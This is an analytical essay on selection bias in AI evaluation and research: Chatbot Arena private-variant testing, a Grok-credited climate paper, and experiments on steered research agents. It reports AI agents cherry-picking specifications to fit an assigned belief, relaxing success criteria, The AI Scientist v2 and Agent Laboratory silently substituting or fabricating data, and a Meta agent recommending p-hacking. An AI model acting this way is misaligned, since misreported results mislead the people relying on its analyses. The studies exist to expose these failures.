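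A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Seven of the 27 variants counted as Meta's gave four or fewer usable answers. Other companies can also download Llama and build on it, and one of Nvidia's private models identified itself as "Llama Nemotron". The true number could be somewhat lower than 27, or higher if the script missed some. Meta's lead over other companies also reflects timing, because the researchers happened to be watching in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. But the Arena did not dispute the count in its detailed reply, though it disputed much else.

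Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the 27 variants scored or how Meta chose among them. Llama 4 included models of different sizes, so some variants may have been candidates for different releases. Developers also routinely test several versions before a release. Still, testing 27 variants gave Meta the opportunity to choose one by its Arena score, and the customised Maverick makes it likely that the score influenced the choice.

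In March 2025 the researchers also tested the Arena by submitting two copies of the same model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then compared two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

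The 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap between the two variants is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.03), but a single pair of models is weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, including the Aya models in this test. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. Their co-authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops models. Cohere would benefit from rules that limit its larger rivals, so its researchers' estimates of the damage deserve some caution. The conflict of interest matters less for the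 central fact that companies may test several variants in private, because the Arena itself confirms it.

Private testing also lets companies see what people ask. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

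The study also criticised how the Arena retired models. It found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based only on prompts from its time in the Arena, and the mix of prompts changed over time. The share in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early did not benefit from the increase.

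### The luckiest of 27

Choosing the best of several scores, known as best-of-N selection, inflates the result even if the models are identical, because the highest score usually belongs to the model that was luckiest with its voters. The size of the inflation depends on the number of variants and how noisy each score is.

The noise comes from the limited number of votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of its score after n votes is about 347/√n points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If N identical models have normally distributed scores, the highest score exceeds their true score, on average, by the standard deviation times a factor that grows slowly with N. The factor is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

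| Identical variants tested | Expected gain after 1,000 votes each | Expected gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A company that tests 27 identical models with 1,000 votes each can thus expect the highest-scoring one to be rated about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead should win 53% of battles instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. But that lead can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, as the four models ranked between the two copies of Aya Vision 8B suggest.

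Much larger figures have also circulated. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality, and a summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. The body and appendix of the latest version give about 50 points from 20 variants. The 100-point figure seems to be left over from an earlier chart that the Arena had criticised. The text of the researchers' slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, includes neither figure.

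The lower figure is better supported, but both depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. By the calculation above, gaining 100 points from 10 variants would take a standard deviation of about 65 points in their measured scores, and gaining 50 points from 20 would take about 27. With the smaller standard deviation, two randomly chosen variants would differ by 30 points on average, which is at least compatible with the 38-point difference between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B.

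### What new votes can and cannot remove

The Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which stops companies from just reporting their highest score from testing. Willison was disappointed, because a company can still release whichever variant scored highest and quietly withdraw the rest. The rule would prevent a repeat of the two Mavericks if the Arena enforced it strictly, but it would not prevent this best-of-N selection.

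In a longer reply, Arena reported that testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points in a simulation based on real Arena data. This is close to the 14 points in the table, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck can raise a score. Arena added that even this gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at the same time, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

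This argument is correct for errors caused by luck. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 identical models is rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. New voters have no reason to share the earlier voters' accidental preference for it. If the Arena pools old and new votes, the error falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 2 after 9,000. If it counted only the new votes, the expected error would be zero from the start.

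But new votes can't remove a real difference between variants. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and vote noise is 11 points, the variant with the highest measured score will be about 46 points above the group average. Roughly 11 of those points are luck and will fade as more people vote. The other 35 will remain, because Arena voters really do prefer that variant.

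The Arena considers this a good thing. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by its team, says that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the operators said it is positive if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people.

They have a point. The 35 points are correct as a measure of which model Arena voters like best. A company that tried 27 variants may have ended up with a better-liked model than a company that tried one, and its users also benefit if they share the voters' preferences.

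The ranking is a weaker guide to a model's general quality than most readers assume. Arena voters choose to take part, and many of them are developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents. A variant picked for its high score will owe that score partly to general quality and partly to suiting these voters and prompts, and the score doesn't show how much comes from each. Willison mentions bulleted lists and replies of a certain length as features that tend to do well.

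One experiment suggests that gains on Arena-style prompts may not carry over to other tests. Researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two copies trained with Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

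The Arena objected that ArenaHard relies on a language model as its judge, not human votes. That is a good reason not to convert these percentages into Arena points, but a weaker objection to the contrast with MMLU. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't reward better-written replies even if they were an improvement.

The downloadable version of Maverick is perhaps the clearest sign of how far tuning for voters can move a model's rank. It shared a name and, presumably, most of its training with the version entered in the Arena, but it ranked 30 places lower. More votes would not have closed the gap, because it was not due to chance.

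The two sides also disagreed about fairness between companies. The Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues countered that Cohere had never tested private variants before it began this study, and that they found no private models from academic labs. Even if any company can use it, the policy favours those that can afford to train dozens of variants and know the option exists.

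### The rules now

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Maverick problem. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's release must confirm in writing that the version on the Arena is identical to the one it will release, and commit publicly to making the model generally available within two weeks. If the released model differs, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version. Companies must keep a listed model accessible for at least 30 days, and once the test of a public model has begun, a bad score is not grounds for stopping it.

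To guard against lucky scores, the Arena now also marks a model's score as "preliminary" if a company tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. In 2025 the Arena had promised to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 variants at once. It no longer specifies how many new votes are enough. It now publishes a list of retired models.

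Companies may still test several variants of an unreleased model. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and usually collects at least 1,000 votes. The Arena then tells the company the result privately, shares conversation data with it, and removes the variant from the site. A company can withdraw a variant before the test is complete.

Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to limit the number of variants per company and to publish every variant's score permanently. The Arena has done neither. Willison had asked only for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants the company had tried and their scores. The policy doesn't require that either, so a reader who sees a new model in first place still can't tell whether it was the company's only entry or the best of 27.

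## The climate paper credited to Grok 3

The documents someone gives a finished model can determine its answer, just as training data can. On 21 March 2025 a small journal published a paper that named xAI's language model Grok 3 as its lead author. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions have a negligible effect on the climate, and that natural causes such as the Sun explain the warming. This contradicts an overwhelming scientific consensus.

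The human co-authors were Jonathan Cohler, a clarinettist with a physics degree; David Legates, a retired geography professor; Willie Soon, an astrophysicist; and Franklin Soon, a high school student. Legates and Willie Soon had disputed human-caused warming for years, but the people who promoted the paper emphasized the AI's role instead. *The Climate Scam is Over* (Malone, 2025) presented the paper as a sign that AI would soon become the standard way to review scientific data. The newsletter writer Blackmon called the paper a "sterile analysis by AI tech", free of funders who dictate conclusions in advance.

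### What the co-authors gave the model

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Grok wrote the whole manuscript while the co-authors were "steering its development". They noticed that Grok had left out recent papers by authors such as Soon and the physicist Hermann Harde. They raised these papers in their conversation with Grok, which then revised its assessment. Grok's earlier assessment was therefore at least partly different, but nobody outside the group knows how different because the co-authors didn't publish the earlier draft.

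The finished paper has 47 references. Ten list Soon, Legates or Harde as an author, and another 13 mainly concern future emissions scenarios, which have no bearing on what caused past warming. One reference is a lecture video that the co-authors accessed on 13 March, a week after submitting the paper, so they were still adding sources during the review.

The paper also lists datasets, including satellite temperatures, records from 114 US weather stations, sea ice measurements and climate model output. It doesn't specify which figures Grok calculated from these data and which it took from the cited papers, and it includes no code. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who tracks scientific malpractice, pointed out that it includes no prompts either (Jacob, in *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a fact check for the news agency AFP). The co-authors have not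 disclosed how many rounds of correction there were, whether Grok read whole papers or only summaries, or whether they gave it the published criticism of the papers they added. Readers also can't rule out that the co-authors started several conversations and kept the one they liked best, though there is no evidence that they did.

Adding a paper missing from a draft is normal. But Soon knew what his own papers concluded, and the co-authors describe no similar effort to find opposing work. That comes close to cherry-picking as defined here, even if they believed they were correcting an oversight.

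### Human emissions as 4% of the carbon cycle

The paper's first argument is that people emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, only 4% of the 230 billion that pass through the atmosphere. The percentage is about right, but the paper leaves out that oceans and plants take up more CO₂ than they release.

The paper equates a rise of 140 parts per million (ppm) in CO₂ with 298 billion tonnes of carbon, or 2.13 billion tonnes per ppm. Its figures for 2020 are a rise of 2.0 ppm, or about 4.3 billion tonnes, and human emissions of about 9.3 billion tonnes. On these figures, nature removed about 5 billion tonnes more than it released, so it cannot have caused that year's increase, however large its gross flows were.

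The paper also emphasizes that the pandemic lockdowns of 2020 had no visible effect on the CO₂ curve. The lockdowns cut emissions by 0.7 billion tonnes, which is at most 0.33 ppm. The paper estimates that natural sources release 5 billion tonnes, or more than 2 ppm, in a single El Niño year, so there is no reason to expect the lockdowns to show in the curve.

A related argument compares two different quantities. An average CO₂ molecule stays in the air for about four years before the ocean or a plant absorbs it, but another molecule usually takes its place. The paper rejects the estimate of more than 100 years from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but that estimate is for how long a raised concentration takes to fall again, so both numbers can be correct.

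### The Sun and the thermometers

Cohler and colleagues criticise the IPCC for relying on one reconstruction of the Sun's past output when 27 exist. The uncertainty is real, and Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, acknowledged some of it to AFP. But the paper favours the reconstructions that vary most, partly because they match the temperature record better. If someone picks a solar record because it matches temperature, the match is no longer good evidence that the Sun caused the warming. Schmidt also said that the Soon study behind this argument relied on a single outlier, which a recent re-examination had found to be "completely made up".

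Even with the more variable records, the paper estimates that the Sun directly caused only 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming. That is 9% to 25% of the 0.8 to 1.1°C warming estimate it attributes to the IPCC. The paper reaches its headline figure of 50 to 100% by adding a possible amplification by clouds and comparing the result with a smaller warming of about 0.5°C, taken from unadjusted rural stations. Elsewhere it criticizes climate models for assuming too much amplification of CO₂'s effect. It never mentions that the stratosphere has cooled while the surface warmed, a pattern expected from more CO₂ but not from a brighter Sun.

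The paper used sea ice data going back to 1979, but reports that Arctic ice has averaged a stable 4.4 million square kilometres "since 2007", a year that set a record low at the time. The yearly minimum was around 7 million in the 1980s, so starting in 2007 leaves out a loss of more than a third.

The paper compares global climate models with the 114 US stations to show that the models overestimate warming. Those stations cover less than 2% of the Earth's surface, and the network opened only in 2005. The paper finds no significant trend there over 15 years. If the yearly swings of 0.28°C it reports are a standard deviation, a trend would have to exceed about 0.36°C per decade to be significant over that period, so real warming of 0.2°C per decade would usually go undetected. The satellite record the paper cites covers the whole globe and shows warming of 0.13°C per decade from 1979 to 2018,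 or about half a degree in total.

### The co-authors' defence

The co-authors answered AFP's criticism in a Camp Constitution press release, *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*. They insist that Grok "drove the research" with extensive data analysis, and that many of the 47 sources agree with the IPCC. AFP had also reported that Soon received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry over the years. The co-authors deny that funding influenced the work, saying that his employer managed the money and that this paper had no outside funding.

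Mark Neff, an environmental scientist and one of AFP's experts, argued that language models can't reason at all. The co-authors reply that Grok's work on the paper proves it can, which is circular. But Neff's claim is too sweeping, and the case against the paper doesn't depend on it, because a model can reason flawlessly from a set of documents and still be wrong because of what they leave out.

Citing sources on both sides doesn't help much if a paper uses them unequally. The paper cites Zeke Hausfather and colleagues' evaluation of past climate models once, in its introduction, as an example of work "claiming predictive skill". It doesn't discuss the evaluation's results, yet later states that the models have been "repeatedly falsified".

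The co-authors call Bik's request for the prompts an unethical double standard, because nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. They confuse Grok's reasoning with the instructions people gave it. A prompt is closer to the search protocol of a systematic review. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends such reviews as a model for AI-written summaries because reviewers define their search criteria and record which studies they include and exclude. Without such a record, readers cannot tell from a fluent summary whether its sources are representative.

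The best test of the defence would be to ask Grok 3 the same question many times without steering, and see how often it reached the paper's conclusion. The co-authors report no such test. The Nerve describes a related one by the campaign group Global Witness, which put questions to chatbots as two imaginary users. Grok gave reasonable climate information to a user who trusted scientists, but endorsed conspiracy theories to one who distrusted them. The test may have used a different version of Grok, and it had only two personas, but it is a reason not to assume that Grok's conclusions are independent of the person asking. (Any slant from Grok's training, discussed earlier, would come on top of this.)

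Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, told AFP that anybody can claim "I didn't write this, the AI did, so this is unbiased" and that nobody can check it.

On 23 March, Grok's account on X posted that it hadn't written the paper and that its name had been "used without my involvement", and accused the paper of cherry-picking data. The co-authors blame an outdated version of Grok, while Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* describes it as the same version. Either way, the post gives critics little evidence against the paper, because a chatbot answering on X has no record of what another copy wrote in a private conversation, and its answer depends heavily on how users phrase the question. For the same reason, the paper's statement that it represents Grok's "true belief" is very weak evidence. Grok also drafted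 the press release defending the paper, according to a note at the end.

### One-sided documents in controlled tests

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much true but one-sided documents change a model's answers. They wrote 210 questions on 42 contested topics and built a collection of documents for a model to search before answering. They then added documents that all supported one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged all 252 to be supported by their sources and clearly one-sided.

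For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 received the five highest-ranked documents from the search, with instructions to answer only from those. Another model classified the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral. The table shows the percentage of supporting answers minus the percentage of opposing ones when the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the debate documents on a topic.

| Countermeasure | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
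|---|---|---|
| None | +37 | −33 |
| Warning about one-sided material | +26 | −29 |
| Balanced choice of documents | +15 | +4 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

Even a share of 6.4% moved the balance of answers to +12 or −13. Four models from other companies also followed the added documents, though Gemma 4 did so only slightly when the documents were opposing.

The warning did little by itself because an instruction can't supply the missing documents. Telling Grok to be objective wouldn't have supplied them either. The remedy that worked best was a fixed quota of two documents for each side and one neutral document. That suits questions on which both sides have good arguments, but on the causes of global warming, an even split would be a badly skewed sample of the research.

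Yang and colleagues required their models to rely on the supplied documents, which probably increased the effect. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left its models free to disagree. It tested their positions on 51 political questions before and after they read long conservative or progressive texts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and five other models changed 6.7% to 18.4%, generally towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own research on the web instead, they changed only 1.7% to 10.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the research tool gave them short excerpts rather than whole books, but it fits the idea that choosing what a model reads gives a person more influence than choosing only the topic.

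Answers to factual questions may be harder to sway. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a fact-checking system whose searches the researchers slanted for or against 500 claims. When they slanted the searches in favour, about half of the retrieved documents were new, but the system's verdicts shifted only modestly. The cause of global warming is also a factual question, so a slanted search alone might not have swayed Grok. But its co-authors went further by objecting to what it had left out and continuing until it revised its assessment.

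### The journal and a second paper

The paper appeared in *Science of Climate Change*, a journal whose stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the IPCC. A Norwegian group that opposes mainstream climate science runs the journal, and Science Feedback reported in *What is peer-review?* that it could not find the journal in several major databases of scientific journals. A journal with this aim selects papers by their conclusions, even if its reviewers are careful.

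The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission. According to its website, at least two reviewers assess each paper, but this one acknowledges only "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief". The editor-in-chief is Harde, who wrote or co-wrote nine of the 47 references. The review also missed plain errors, such as the figure of 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon for human emissions since 1750. That is about three times too high, apparently because someone confused tonnes of carbon with tonnes of CO₂. Reputable journals don't accept an AI as an author, since it can't take responsibility for the work.

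In 2026, the four human co-authors and two more colleagues published another paper in the same journal, this one disputing measurements of ocean warming. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* (2026) reports that this time they listed no AI as an author, and called the rule against it "prejudice and discrimination". They instead thanked Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for help that included the literature synthesis and "critical independent 'peer review'". Using four models instead of one doesn't make a review independent if the authors choose the material given to all four.

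The new paper argues that the nearly 4,000 robotic floats that measure ocean temperature are too few to show whether the oceans are warming. Henri Drake, an Earth scientist at the University of California, Irvine, disagreed, replying that the network's designers chose the number of floats to achieve the precision they needed. Drake also doubts that scientists should spend time rebutting such papers now that AI has made them so easy to produce.

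## AI agents that analyse the same data with opposite beliefs

Grok's co-authors steered the model towards one conclusion and published no record of how they did it. Researchers can study this kind of steering under controlled conditions by giving many AI agents identical data, telling some to believe one answer and others the opposite, and logging every analysis the agents run.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou had AI agents with opposite beliefs analyse the same data on four questions that human researchers disagree about: whether immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. The title borrows a statisticians' phrase for the many reasonable choices an analyst makes on the way to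 a result, most of which readers never see.

For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. One immigration prompt described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted much looser laws and thought immigration may even increase that support. Every prompt included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a result to reach.

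The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each agent tried ten specifications per round for ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

### Immigration and welfare

The agents with pro-immigration prompts tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration prompts tended to report that it lowers support. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, so for a rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population, the pro-immigration agents estimated a change in welfare support that was 2 points higher than the anti-immigration agents' estimate. By comparison, the median estimate across 4,392 specifications that agents tried on this question was about −0.002.

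In an earlier study, 42 human teams analysed the same surveys, and the estimates of the two camps differed by 0.028. The gap between the two groups of agents was about 72% as large. The agent groups differed far more than the human camps in statistical significance, which depends on the estimate divided by its standard error. The average of that ratio differed by 5.7 between the agent groups and by 0.6 between the human camps.

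Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.008 but was still very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000001). Agents with opposite beliefs analysed identical data in both experiments, so their choices explain the whole gap each time. The experiment with shuffled data also shows that agents can reach opposite conclusions when there is no real relationship to find, because they can choose among chance patterns.

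The choice that mattered most was how to measure immigration. An agent could use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (net migration). Specifications that used stocks usually gave negative estimates, while those that used flows gave positive ones much more often. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. Both measures are standard, so neither choice looks suspicious in a report.

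Estimates based on stocks are hard to compare with those based on flows, though. A net inflow of 1% of the population is unusual, whereas stocks often differ by many points between countries, so the estimated effect of "one percentage point" can be much larger for flows. Part of the 0.020 gap may therefore come from the difference in units. But a gap remained when Miao and colleagues made every agent use stocks and the same index of welfare support. A gap also appeared with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

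The other three questions produced the same pattern. Agents that believed coffee is beneficial reported better effects than agents that believed it is harmful. On social media and gut bacteria, agents that believed there was an effect reported larger effects than agents that doubted there was one.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened over the following rounds as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again at the end because the result each agent chose to report fitted its assigned belief better than its average result in the tenth round. Both the search and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

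The agents' notes show how their analyses diverged. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that other differences between countries could explain the pattern. It decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

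The objection is reasonable, and a careful analyst might have raised it whatever the result, but only the agent whose result went against its prompt did so. Meng warned about this kind of selective checking for errors in code, and here it affected the choice of model. The agent's remedy was to compare countries only with themselves, which across the 4,392 specifications made the positive estimate its prompt favoured slightly less likely. The agent didn't need to know in advance which choice would help, as long as it kept trying alternatives when a result went against its prompt.

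### What reviewers could see

After a separate agent repaired faulty calculations of uncertainty, another AI model, GPT-5.4, reviewed all 160 reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and the gaps above come only from these reports. Pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs.

People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the reports without knowing that an AI had written them. Each report had three reviewers, and a majority passed it in 31 cases (78%). The AI's verdict matched the majority's on 28 of the 40, but two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the reports at random would agree on about 25.

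The reviewers read a summary of one specification, roughly what they would see in a published paper, and had instructions not to fail an analysis merely because they would have made a different choice. The high pass rates are therefore weak evidence that the estimates were right, and better evidence that competent reviewers who see only one specification can't tell that someone picked it from 100. Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the whole range of results from reasonable analyses, a method discussed below under audits.

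One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone who wanted a particular answer could run 20 complete analyses for about $34 and publish the one that best supported it.

### Told to believe, or told to search

Earlier in 2026 Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had found that a stated belief alone did much less. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions:

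- whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
- whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely

The study compared five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and one told it to assume that the hypothesis was true. The other two ordered the agent to look for support for the hypothesis. The milder one asked for an "exhaustive specification search" and told the agent to present the most supportive defensible result as the main finding. The stronger one added that the user didn't care how the agent found that result and that the report must not mention the instruction.

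The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest instruction to search than with the sceptical one. The difference ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for programming. The share differed only modestly between agents told to expect a true hypothesis and agents told to expect a false one.

The two instructions to search also produced more bad analyses. An AI reviewer rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under them, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three instructions. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences in support but did not eliminate them.

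Bertran and colleagues compare these instructions to what people tell coding assistants. A user who mentions that a hypothesis seems plausible is giving something like the optimistic instruction, and one who asks for evidence in its favour is telling the assistant to search for support.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

In June 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues returned to immigration and welfare in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran each of two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times with neutral instructions, 20 times with an anti-immigration belief, and 20 times with an order to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent had to write a plan before analysing the data and state at the end whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

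| Instructions | Claude Code runs declaring support | Codex runs declaring support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief changed some of the agents' methods but not their average estimates, and the small rise in supporting verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdicts greatly but its estimates only slightly. The share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The instruction had little effect on Codex.

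Claude Code mostly reached the new verdict from the old estimates by not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans set such a rule, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When the prompt asked for supporting results, only 8 plans did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. Agents relaxed a rule in only three runs. In one of these, the test the agent had planned to rely on was not significant, and the agent switched to counting how many estimates pointed in the right direction.

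"The same estimates" here means the same average, which Alizadeh and colleagues took over every model an agent ran, and there could be more than 50. An agent could run the same models as before but base its conclusion on the few that suit the hypothesis, and that average wouldn't change. The result therefore doesn't rule out selection among estimates, but it does place most of Claude Code's bias at the stage where the agent interprets its results, so someone who checked only the tables would miss it.

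### Why belief mattered in one experiment

The three experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the July experiment, all agents had to try 100 specifications, look at the results as they went and report one, so their beliefs only had to determine which direction of result they favoured. Bertran and colleagues let their agents decide how much to search unless the prompt ordered a search, and conclusions shifted strongly only when it was ordered.

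An agent's belief seems to influence its search only after the agent has seen results from the data. In the first round of the July experiment, agents chose their specifications before seeing any results, and opposite beliefs made almost no difference. In the June experiment, agents had to write a plan, so they also chose their methods before seeing results, and their beliefs had no detectable effect on the estimates.

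The July prompts also emphasised the belief more than the phrase "stated belief" implies. Each of the ten rounds began by instructing the agent to recall its perspective. The prompts with a belief also instructed the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important, which comes close to permission to choose among them.

Other differences probably matter less. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity that agents had to estimate, which gave the agents less freedom, but the July gap remained under a similar restriction. They also counted yes-or-no conclusions, which can stay the same when an estimate shifts. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no belief, so they should expect only about half the gap between two opposite beliefs, and 20 runs per group could be too few to detect it.

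All of this is inference, because the experiments also used different models and no one has varied these features one at a time. A useful test would repeat the July experiment once without the reminders and once with a plan that agents couldn't change after seeing results.

### Which datasets research agents choose

People supplied the dataset in these experiments, but some AI systems carry out a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the finished paper, and must choose the test datasets themselves.

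Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, tend to choose easy benchmarks. They invented a puzzle in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, so it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order. They also gave each dataset an invented "best score so far", which was higher for easier datasets. The systems had to choose four of the datasets.

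The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 project plans. When the researchers left out the earlier scores, it named them in 308 of another 1,000 plans. The table shows how difficult the chosen datasets were.

| Difficulty | With earlier scores | Without earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47% | 18% |
| Moderate | 16% | 18% |
| Standard | 12% | 23% |
| Hard | 9% | 18% |
| Extreme | 16% | 23% |

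The system clearly used the scores to choose benchmarks, but not obviously to make its results look good. It chose before running any experiments, and a high earlier score is hard to beat. It may have treated high scores as a sign that a benchmark was well established. Whatever the reason, a reader who sees only the new method's accuracy will get too favourable an impression of it.

Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, and in 80% when it had no scores. Because the researchers shuffled the list, this favoured no particular dataset, but a user who put the easy ones first would get an easy test.

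The systems showed more signs of cherry-picking when choosing which of their own results to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst by their scores on training and validation data (examples held back for comparing versions). When the best experiment also had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82% of the time and never chose the worst. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score, the system chose that experiment 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory chose the worst experiment 1% of the time before the reversal and 10% after it. When a system selects an experiment by its test score, that score is partly luck, as it is for the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena.

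Both systems also sometimes replaced the data. In a separate test, the researchers secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% after using a smaller sample of the data or making up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two of 20 runs, apparently to save time in at least one.

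Both systems are from 2025 and ran on models that developers have since surpassed, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the flaw in how the systems chose results is partly in their design. Both gave the test scores to the component that picked the winner, and a better model in that position would also receive them.

### A company's agent and the unfavourable days

An agent in real use has also recommended selective analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's employees retrieve and interpret results from the company's many A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to randomly chosen groups of users. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result), for example by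 removing the readings from unfavourable days.

Some employees had asked for this, and such requests occasionally worked. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the new version came out significantly better. Another wrote that an experiment would become significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to exclude that date.

Meta designed the agent for accuracy. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code computes every figure. More than half of the agent's 97 sets of specialised instructions cover how to check whether a result can be trusted. These safeguards don't prevent selection, because when some days are left out, the figures for the remaining days are still correct.

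Suppose a change to a product has no effect, the test lasts 14 days, and the days are independent and equally noisy. The chance of finding a significant improvement at the usual threshold is 2.5%. If an analyst always drops the worst day, the chance rises to about 6%, and if they always drop the three worst days, it rises to nearly 20%.

Dropping a day can be justified, for example if the logging system had a fault. The exclusion must then cover every day with that fault, including days when the new version did well. The second employee started from the desired result and wanted a reason to fit it, which is cherry-picking whether or not the agent found one.

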